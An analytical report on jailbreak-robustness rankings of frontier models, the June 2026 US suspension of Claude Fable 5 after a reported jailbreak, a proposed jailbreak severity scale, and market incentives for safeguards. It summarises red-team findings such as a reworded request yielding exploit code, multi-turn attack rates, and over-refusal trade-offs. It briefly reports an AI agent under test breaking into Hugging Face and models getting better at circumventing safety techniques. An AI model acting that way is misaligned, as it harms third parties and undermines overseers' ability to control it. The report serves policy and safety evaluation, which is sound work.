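Both rankings put GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of the other two models, but they order the models within each pair differently. The gaps differ even more. On the Stanford benchmark, Grok 4 has less than half of GPT-5's score, while in CASI's October table it was only about three points behind. A company willing to pay a little extra for safety might therefore pay for GPT-5 if it relied on the Stanford benchmark, but not if it relied on CASI's table.

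These overlaps are too few to measure agreement precisely, but they suggest that a buyer can trust a ranking to identify a very weak model, especially if a second tester gets the same result. A difference of a few places among the better models deserves much less weight.

### Static attacks and expert attackers

FAR.AI used only static attacks, so its zeros are weak evidence of how a model would fare against a patient expert. AISI, which had much more access and help from OpenAI than an ordinary attacker would, often broke GPT-5.6 within hours. FAR.AI replies that a model that fails even static attacks clearly has a problem. This defends the Minimal Standard well but the ranking less well, because two models that both withstand static attacks may differ greatly against adaptive ones.

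In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74 percent on GPT-5.4, so the models seemed almost equally resistant. When the attacks continued over several messages, the rates rose to 11.16 percent on Opus and 24.68 percent on GPT-5.4, more than double the Opus rate. The multi-message rates matter much more to a buyer whose product allows long conversations.

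Gray Swan has an advantage here because its attacks come from Arena contests, where people adapt to each model's answers. But an attack adapted to one model becomes static if Gray Swan replays it unchanged against another. Artificial Analysis has so far used common attack methods and plans to add more sophisticated ones. F5's separate ranking for agents covers attacks with several steps, and its results can differ considerably from CASI's. The August agent ranking placed GPT-5.4 Mini first and Microsoft's Phi-4 seventh, even though Phi-4 had by far the lowest performance score on the list. A less capable model may resist some attacks because it can't carry them out, rather than because it has good safeguards.

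### Training to the test

A developer could learn to block the attacks in a ranking without making its model harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI's ranking is fairly vulnerable to this because most of its techniques are public and FAR.AI offers the unredacted report to leading developers so they can fix what it found. However, FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to revise the test regularly. Some training to the test is desirable if the test serves as a minimum standard. If every developer learned to block these attacks, casual attackers would have a harder time, but the ranking would be less useful to buyers choosing between models.

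Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. But the Arena supplies both these tests and the attacks that Gray Swan sells to developers for training. A paying developer may therefore have trained on attacks that resemble the test, even if it never saw the exact items. A rival that doesn't buy the service would be at a disadvantage even if its model were just as hard to break by other means. Gray Swan could address this by testing every model with some attacks that it has never sold.

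The Safety Index is more exposed because four of its five components are public, and a developer can train a model to refuse the exact harmful requests in a published set. Artificial Analysis has so far done more to guard against training on test questions in its Intelligence Index, which measures capability. In October 2026, it announced a new version that bases 60 percent of the score on private test sets or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also removed public questions from one component test.

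F5 seems to change its attacks regularly, which makes its results harder to compare between months. It could avoid most of this problem by running the old and new attacks on the same models in the month of a change and publishing both results. Readers could then see how much of a fall in a score came from the new attacks.

Tests can also favour a model by accident. An earlier Scale AI safety ranking used prompts chosen by someone who had neither written them nor seen any model's answers. But the prompt writers had practised mainly on three models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and Scale AI acknowledged that this could help or hurt those models. The same problem could affect any ranking that relies on attacks from human experts, because people get better at breaking the models they use most. Timm and colleagues reduced this risk by not tailoring their expert-chosen attacks to any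 particular model.

### Sponsors, customers and partners

Most of the organisations behind these rankings have commercial ties to the industry they rank.

| Ranking | Who runs it | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI, a nonprofit | Tests models for developers |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, a security company | Sells testing and training material to developers |
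| Safety Index | Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models | Worked with companies that make models or sell security |
| CASI | F5, a security company | Sells the red-teaming product behind the index |

FAR.AI has the least obvious financial stake in the order of its ranking. Before publication, it gave the companies an unredacted version so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. They had a chance to object, but the published results were still embarrassing for Google and xAI.

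Gray Swan has a more direct conflict of interest because it depends on AI developers for business. Google DeepMind helped fund the new Arena's prizes, as Kahn reported, and OpenAI did not. Yet the two new OpenAI models did better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon on both misuse tests above. Three models are a small sample, but this is not the order one would expect if sponsors could buy a high ranking.

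Less obvious influence is harder to rule out. Gray Swan's changelog for December 2, 2026 includes results for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that Gray Swan publishes scores for a model containing its own technology. The changelog also credits Meta on the benchmark for cheating by agents. Gray Swan has an independence policy, invites readers to report errors, and lets anyone reuse its charts and data. These measures help, but outsiders can't check the results by rerunning tests whose items are kept secret to protect them from developers. A government institute could reduce this problem by confidentially checking a sample of the items and answers.

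Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and 24 other organisations supported the work, including Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale AI. NVIDIA and Microsoft both make models, and several other partners sell security services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the named partners. The partners helped identify which harms were of most concern, so they had a say in what the index covers. The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where people disagree about the right answer. This would be a serious gap in a general measure of AI safety, but it matters less for jailbreaks because the index covers weapons and cyberattacks.

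F5's incentive differs from Gray Swan's because F5 addresses its index to companies that use AI. As a security vendor, F5 benefits if those companies believe that models' built-in defenses are inadequate. Yet it has given several Anthropic models scores above 97, which gives companies little reason to buy extra protection. The scores change often, which is a stronger reason for caution than any sign of bias.

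None of these ties shows that a ranking is dishonest. But an outsider can test for favouritism only where rankings cover the same models, and the newest rankings have had little time to build up that overlap. If a tester regularly ranked its customers higher than other testers did, that would be much stronger evidence of bias than a contract alone.

### What a single score leaves out

The model that Davies described took hours to break in biology but minutes elsewhere. Any single score would place it somewhere in the middle, understating its resistance in biology and overstating it elsewhere.

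FAR.AI's headline count is also misleading, because an attack that works in only one domain counts as a universal jailbreak of the whole model. However, FAR.AI publishes separate results for each domain, which show how well Grok 4.5 did on biology. Gray Swan likewise reports chemical and biological misuse separately. CASI gives a single score for everything from weapons to policy breaches, so a model could lose points for swearing as well as for helping with an attack. The Safety Index is also a single score, although Artificial Analysis plots refusal rates separately.

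The Stanford results show that the choice of categories can change the winner. GPT-5 had the higher average and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.98 to 0.81 on what the benchmark calls system and operational risks. But Claude led by 0.88 to 0.83 on content safety. A company choosing a chatbot for the public might reasonably prefer Claude, and one worried about attacks on its computer systems might prefer GPT-5.

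*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared models that handle text and images, and concluded that safety depends on the type of content, the language and how testers measure it. FAR.AI included some attacks that use images and translation, but did not break down its results by language. A bank that serves customers in Arabic or Vietnamese would need results for those languages, because an average across all attacks doesn't show whether the safeguards hold in them.

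## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic considered the weakness minor, and very few outsiders could examine it. A few weeks later, in the summer of 2026, the model finished at or near the top of the rankings that included it.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gave customers several reasons to trust Fable's safeguards. The bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner had also sent Fable single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly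 known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. Anthropic also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

On Thursday evening, Amazon called government officials about a report in which its researchers described getting past Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies, which Axios did not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

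Amazon was a surprising source for such a complaint. It sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had invested about $8 billion in the company and committed up to $25 billion more. Fortune also reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. An investor with that much to lose is a more believable critic than a rival. But Amazon's motives remain unclear. Its spokesperson told Axios only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

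On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed on sale.

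*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

### A report that few people had read

The Amazon researchers had reworded a request that Fable normally refused, and the model then identified several software flaws. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On June 30, it reported tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws.

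The June 30 account added a detail missing from the first statement: in one case, Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still described the episode as routine defensive work. Yet it later listed exploit development among the things Fable's classifiers should stop, and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. This part of the finding therefore looks like a real but small failure of the safeguards. Anthropic's better argument is that the failure gave an attacker nothing new, because all eight other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

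Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, read the report at Anthropic's request. She believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had worked with code containing known or deliberately planted flaws, and had needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. She thought the order was hasty and misguided because defenders need a model to find, repair and test flaws, and attempts to block this behaviour would make the model worse at defence.

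Moussouris was not neutral by a court's standard, since Anthropic chose her and she publicly campaigned against the order. But she said in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her, and her description of the report matches the company's on the main facts. About 100 security professionals, including employees of Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so the letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak, though it is good evidence of how much defenders valued the model.

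The government's case is harder to assess because most of it comes from unnamed people. One source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated. The source said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the jailbreak or paused access.

That criticism would be stronger if Anthropic had known about the problem for some time. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Kahn could not establish when Amazon first contacted the company. Anthropic evidently had the report before the order, because it had already sent a copy to Moussouris. It also refused the government's requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. That refusal was either overconfident or a reasonable decision not to recall a product over a minor fault, depending on what officials told the company. Anthropic says they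 told it very little.

The two sides were also answering different questions. Anthropic asked what this jailbreak had added to the tools attackers already had. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Someone focused on the model's full abilities may be alarmed by any gap in its safeguards, even one that has so far exposed nothing special, because a better attacker might widen it. Anthropic's tests on weaker models cannot rule that out, because they cover only what the gap has exposed so far.

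The public could not settle any of this, and customers lost a product without an agreed explanation. Anthropic and Axios traced the order to Amazon's report, while 0DIN attributed it to a different jailbreak that a well-known researcher had published online.

### How Fable came back

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1.

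Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's involvement and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, Anthropic said, the model might provide information that was not detailed enough to help an attacker. As with OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6, the figure covers only an attack the developer has already seen.

The fix also looks odd given Anthropic's own evidence. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. An attacker may therefore lose little if Opus answers the request. Meanwhile, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

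Moussouris had predicted this harm. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the organisations most in need of help would never qualify for Mythos and would have to make do with the weaker model. She also warned that every American developer was now under pressure to block too much to avoid an order of its own. She gave no measurements for either claim, but developers do have this incentive, because they can easily show officials that they block more requests, while the work that defenders fail to finish is hard to count.

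CAISI's opinion should have been the most useful evidence in the dispute. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so if Anthropic reported this accurately, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards it had treated as grounds for a suspension. But CAISI does not appear to have published its assessment, so outsiders cannot check which attacks it tried, how long it spent, or whether it expressed any reservations.

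Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Before the launch three weeks earlier, the government had helped test the safeguards and had known about the planned release, but by the end of June it was approving the model.

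### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Both sides might have argued more productively if they had agreed on how to rate a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

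Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The right-hand column below is an unofficial illustration of how the axes apply to the Amazon report, based on the public accounts.

| Axis | What raises the score | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's tests on other models are right |
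| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill | Probably middling: simple wording, then manual work |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | High, since a simple rewording was enough |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to its best public model being removed from sale would get that rating. If an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other three axes would count too. The rating could therefore depend on whether the jailbreak helped an attacker slightly or not at all, which is roughly what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

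Assessors can raise the total but not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. Moussouris argued against the order on the grounds that the behaviour in the Amazon report could not meaningfully be fixed at all. An official could use the same argument to justify a higher rating, although the draft does not make clear whether assessors can raise the rating of a finding that has already stopped at zero.

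Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure the extra danger from one jailbreak, but it means a developer's rating can improve without any work on its safeguards. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the developer's model gives attackers less new capability, so its severity falls.

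CNAS proposed another set of four axes while Fable was still offline. They are universality, depth (whether a jailbreak works for one message or lasts through a long task), the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely people can obtain it. Under both schemes, a narrow jailbreak yielding widely available help would probably not count as very severe. A more important difference is who would do the scoring. Anthropic's draft is a tool for developers and governments to share, whereas CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process in which they reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government decides how to respond. Under that process, officials would have had to check Anthropic's claim about weaker models for themselves.

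Even with an agreed scale, a buyer could not tell how robust a model is. The scale rates one jailbreak at a time, and a model with no known severe jailbreaks may have had few attackers. The scale could still make public statements easier to interpret. If Anthropic's later claim about finding no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1 refers to this scale, it does not rule out that testers found one rated high.

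### Why the test results did not protect it

Fable's testers had mostly checked whether a jailbreak could get the model to give a wide range of dangerous help. The government acted because someone had obtained a small amount of help of a disputed kind. Resistance to broad jailbreaks was almost no defence against a narrow one, as Anthropic had effectively warned customers at launch when it wrote that preventing jailbreaks altogether was probably impossible.

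The tests also concentrated on plainly harmful requests. The Amazon researchers found problems with work that can help either attackers or defenders, where Anthropic had to decide how much to block. A model can pass every test of overtly malicious requests and still do work that some officials would prefer it refused. Testing cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about what the model should refuse.

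People normally discount a single piece of bad news about something with a strong reputation, but Fable's record was only three days old. Anthropic's long list of tests may even have made the company seem complacent. The source who said it lacked seriousness also called it "overly confident".

This matters for incentives as well as fairness, because a penalty that falls on nearly every developer gives none of them much reason to do better. Suppose a careful developer has a 95 percent chance of at least one narrow jailbreak in a year and a 20 percent chance of a universal one, while for a careless developer the chances are 100 and 90 percent. If a suspension costs $200 million and the government imposes one after any jailbreak, being careful saves an expected $10 million a year. If the government suspends only models with universal jailbreaks, being careful saves an expected $140 million.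 The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from Anthropic's claim that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

Officials might reply that they punished Anthropic for its response to the jailbreak, not for the jailbreak itself. Such a rule would reward developers for fixing problems quickly, which is largely within their control. But developers would need to know the rule in advance, including how quickly they must act and how serious a jailbreak must be for the rule to apply. No such rule was public in June 2026.

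### What the suspension cost

Anthropic published no figure for revenue or customers lost to the suspension. It listed the episode as a risk in the prospectus for its public share offering and warned that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes a warning about "material revenue losses". That warning refers to events in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

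*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11,555 million for April to June, which is about $127 million a day, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of that, and none of its users had switched to another Claude model, the lost revenue would have been roughly $230 million, or 2 percent of the quarter's total. The real figure could well be lower, because Opus 4.8 was still available and many subscribers had been getting Fable at no extra charge during its first two weeks.

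Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after the suspension, from 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The suspension is unlikely to be the main cause, because nearly all of it fell in the second quarter and Fable was on sale throughout the third. Nolan does not mention the suspension as a factor, but does mention price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

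There is also no sign that customers left in large numbers. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, was about 900 percent. These figures rule out a collapse in demand, but growth that fast could hide a modest loss of trust. If customers responsible for a twentieth of current spending had left in protest, retention would have fallen from about 947 percent to 900, and nobody outside the company would have noticed.

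A safeguard may have lost Anthropic more customers than the jailbreak did. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks, and it conceded in June that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Fable's data-retention issues among the reasons for the weaker third quarter, along with stronger rivals and disappointment with several Opus models, and does not include the suspension. This is one commentator's judgment, though it fits the model by Zhang and colleagues, in which every customer feels the inconvenience of a better product but only some give it credit for quality.

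Investors could also have punished Anthropic. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated in June that the order had cut the chance of Anthropic pricing its share offering by May 21, 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent. It expected the damage to come from Anthropic having to disclose that the government could switch off its main product, rather than from lost demand. Anthropic nevertheless filed publicly for the offering on October 26, 2026.

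### The government as gatekeeper

When a product mainly endangers strangers, someone other than the customer has to penalise bad quality. In June 2026 the US government took that role, as the pollution regulator had in Gujarat, and acted within a day of Amazon's call. But the Gujarat factories had a legal limit that auditors measured them against, whereas Anthropic had no published limit and could not have known beforehand which jailbreak would make it lose the right to sell.

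An informal standard did emerge. The administration official told Axios that anything at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The Center for AI Safety reports that officials had similar concerns about cyberattacks. The GPT-5.6 delay is the closest parallel to the Fable order, although OpenAI agreed to it before a general release and had no product to recall.

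The government therefore held back models from the two companies that went on to do best in FAR.AI's July ranking. Officials selected for capability, which is defensible because a robust model with exceptional hacking skills may be more dangerous than a fragile one with ordinary skills. But this approach gives developers little credit for robustness. According to 0DIN, its researchers had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the suspension cut their testing short, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, and Anthropic's system was already sending it the requests that Fable could not safely answer.

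A better test of the government's priorities would be how it treated models with strong capabilities and weak safeguards. Grok 4.5 came last in FAR.AI's July ranking and last on security in the August CASI index (F5, 2026). It is unclear whether officials pressured its developer, publicly or privately. If they did, a poor ranking may hurt a developer after all. Otherwise, developers have reason to conclude that a good relationship with the White House matters more than a good score.

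One person familiar with the matter called the arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not defy the White House. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, based on technical facts and applied equally to every leading developer. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic approach, with CAISI and the National Security Agency in central roles.

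A licensing process could make outside testing an asset to developers, which customer demand has not done so far. A developer whose safeguards held up would get to market sooner, which may be worth far more than a small price premium. For this to work, the government would have to say how much robustness it requires and accept that narrow jailbreaks will still occur. Otherwise, a developer's safest course is to block more harmless work and stay on good terms with officials.

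Tying market access to one government may also change who does the testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Anthropic's next model before its release in September 2026. No public evidence establishes that the June order was the reason. But AISI had come closer than most to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and its loss of early access removed a strong outside check when Anthropic could most easily have acted on the findings.

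The order gave business customers a private reason to care about jailbreaks, since one could interrupt their service. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that companies might need controls on any internal tool or automated agent that sends data to a restricted model, because use by a foreign employee could count as an export. But customers can protect themselves from another interruption without buying the most robust model, either by keeping a second supplier or by choosing a less capable model that officials are unlikely to worry about.

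### Politics and the limits of one case

Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict for months before anyone jailbroke Fable. The federal ban came in February, and Axios describes a long-running battle over what the company's models can do and how the government may use them. The choice of Moussouris as a reviewer apparently made matters worse. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested her involvement might have helped bring on the order. That does not make her technical judgment less sound, but if the source is right, officials were reacting partly to who had defended the safeguards.

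Fortune (2026) noted when the controls ended that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted several of the administration's demands. Anthropic now presents politics as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its October prospectus as warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of the company's views on safety.

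Because there were so many causes, we cannot tell from this episode how much the jailbreak mattered on its own. Officials might have sent a friendlier company a private request and given it a week to respond. They might equally have acted against any company whose model had the abilities of Mythos and whose managers refused to pause it. There has been only one such jailbreak so far, and separating these explanations would take several at companies with different political connections.

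The episode also cannot show how customers respond to a jailbreak, because the government removed the model within hours of the first public reports, before customers could decide whether to leave. When Fable returned, it had a new classifier and a public endorsement from the Commerce Secretary. The news that the model had been powerful enough to alarm the White House may also have attracted some buyers.

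## Whether buyers and developers act on published results

The models in FAR.AI's July ranking stayed on sale, unlike Fable 5 in June, so buyers could have switched from low-ranked models to high-ranked ones. That would have given the developers of the low-ranked models a commercial reason to improve. Developers can also respond to a test without pressure from customers, perhaps because officials are watching, rivals look better, or their own staff care about the result.

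The evidence on customers is mostly indirect. It doesn't include surveys of corporate buyers, experiments on what people would pay for a jailbreak-resistant model, or sales figures for models that ranked badly, though some of this data may exist. The cases below therefore can't show how many buyers already reward robustness. They are better evidence of what customers complain about and how quickly developers respond.

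### What business customers managed to change

Twelve weeks after launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered business customers an alternative to its 30-day data-retention rule. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company released new safeguards for businesses alongside Fable 5.1. Anthropic says these can protect customers as well as keeping no data would, while still letting it police malicious use.

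According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic developed these safeguards with more than 100 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi and Visa, and charges nothing extra for them. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, and the monitoring is automated, without review by Anthropic's staff.

The banks could object to the retention rule because a compliance department can read such a rule before signing a contract, which makes it a search quality. The banks weren't asking for weaker protection against jailbreaks, but the customers who wanted the change can't tell whether the new monitoring catches more or fewer attackers than the old arrangement did. FAR.AI's ranking wouldn't show this either, because it scores the model's answers and leaves out any later investigation of the account.

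There is no obvious price premium for robustness. Fable 5.1 went on sale at the same base price as Fable 5, five weeks after FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak of the older model. Anthropic also charged 75 percent less for reusing material the model had already processed. In Shapiro's model, a reputation for hidden quality lets a seller charge more. However, a company can also benefit through extra sales, and competition may have held the price down whatever customers thought of the safeguards.

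### Adjustments after release

Customers also notice false positives immediately, and a developer can reduce them without a new model. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tracks such changes with 542 biology prompts that specialists wrote and sorted by risk. SecureBio counts how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many harmless or borderline ones it answers. The test does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

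| Model | Period | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless or borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5, 2026 | Steady, near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November 2026 | 88.5% to about 80% | Steady, about 97 to 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two runs during work on SecureBio's original paper | 46% to 74% | Steady |

After a week, Opus 5.5 answered about 50% more harmless questions, and its refusals of dangerous ones barely changed. Anthropic has written that it keeps reducing false positives. Customers had asked for fewer of them, and on this test they got that without a loss of safety. The test can't show whether the looser filters also became easier to bypass with a jailbreak.

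In Grok 4.7, by contrast, the share of hazardous prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 11.5 to about 20 percent. It was already answering nearly every harmless prompt, so there was little room for improvement there. The extra answers are not all dangerous, because some of the hazardous prompts concern research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss. But a customer who chose Grok 4.7 in early October because of its refusals would have seen no sign of the change in ordinary use. SecureBio attributes the recent changes in both models to blocks that the developers apply at the service level, which can change while the model's name stays the same.

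The pressure to loosen safeguards is probably strongest in computer security. A developer can block most biology questions and annoy only a minority of customers, but Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Cognitive Revolution that this cannot work for cyberattacks. Writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's software on a computer, is similar to writing an ordinary driver, and coding agents bring in the revenue.

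Gleave also gave an example of customers switching models when safeguards get in the way. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators had to use a model with downloadable weights to analyse the attack, because the closed models refused to help. Developers would want to keep users like these, but because of the safeguards they turned to a product that is much easier to misuse.

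### Public interest without a named loser

Some organisations expect buyers to want safety comparisons. Artificial Analysis, for example, writes that its new Safety Index aims to help users and decision-makers choose suitable models. But the 26 partners behind the accompanying list of risks are technology companies and research organisations, with no banks, hospitals or retailers among them. By contrast, Anthropic's work on data retention involved some of the world's largest financial firms.

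The difference suggests that ordinary corporate buyers press harder on privacy than on misuse. The evidence is weak because Artificial Analysis may have picked partners for their technical knowledge, and several of them buy models to build into their own products. The index was also only days old in early December, too new to have affected many purchases.

A much larger audience heard about jailbreaks in November, when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, released the results of covert tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO's staff attacked the four most used AI platforms in spring 2026, two with a scenario about explosives and two with one about the electrical grid. Each platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours.

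GAO labeled the platforms A to D in its results, and its public summary does not match the letters to the names. Readers therefore learn that all four failed, much as readers of AISI's report learned that every system it tested was vulnerable. Even with names, readers could learn little about which platform was best, because GAO assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random. A difference between a platform tested on explosives and one tested on the grid might come from the scenario. Only the two platforms in each pair faced the same task, and both failed.

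Gliha and Freeman (2026) brought the story to television audiences in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. As the headline suggests, the news was about AI in general. A viewer who took it seriously might use AI less or support regulation, but would have no reason to switch from one of these companies to another. The developers evidently faced little pressure to compete on the result. According to Bot Mutiny, their officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

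### The government as a customer

The US government's best-known purchasing decision about Anthropic, the February ban on federal use of the company's models, had nothing to do with jailbreaks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the ban came after Anthropic refused to permit every lawful use, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

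In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic over its designation as a supply-chain risk and ruled that the government had retaliated against the company. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

Safeguards against jailbreaks enforce the developer's restrictions on use. A buyer who dislikes those restrictions gains nothing when they are hard to evade. For that buyer, a model that resists every jailbreak may even be the worse product.

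Governments could instead reward robustness through their purchases, for example by requiring FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes. If such a rule had been in force in July, Google and xAI could not have sold their flagship models to the agencies it covered until the models improved. Losing those sales would be a much more definite penalty than a low ranking. But the proposal comes from the organisation that wrote the standard, and it is not evidence that any agency buys this way.

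Governments have shown more clearly than any other audience for safeguard tests that they can hurt a developer, though the June order was a response to one disputed jailbreak rather than to poor test results. CAISI's praise of Fable's safeguards may have helped the model return, which would be a benefit of good test results. But nobody outside the talks can tell how much the praise mattered compared with the new classifier and Anthropic's promises.

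### What investors read, and what insurers can cover

Investors might care about safeguards even if customers don't, because a disaster could destroy the company. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share prospectus, links the company's unusual structure to its commitment to safety. Buyers of the shares have been told that profit will not always come first, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

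The prospectus also describes misuse as a business risk. By Nolan's count, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the company, including people using its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, which may make it harder to measure how well it has aligned them.

Prospectuses normally list many risks because a company that has warned investors is harder to sue, so the list is poor evidence of how much investors worry. The advantages management chooses to present may be more informative. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If that is right, management did not expect expensive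 safety work to raise the share price.

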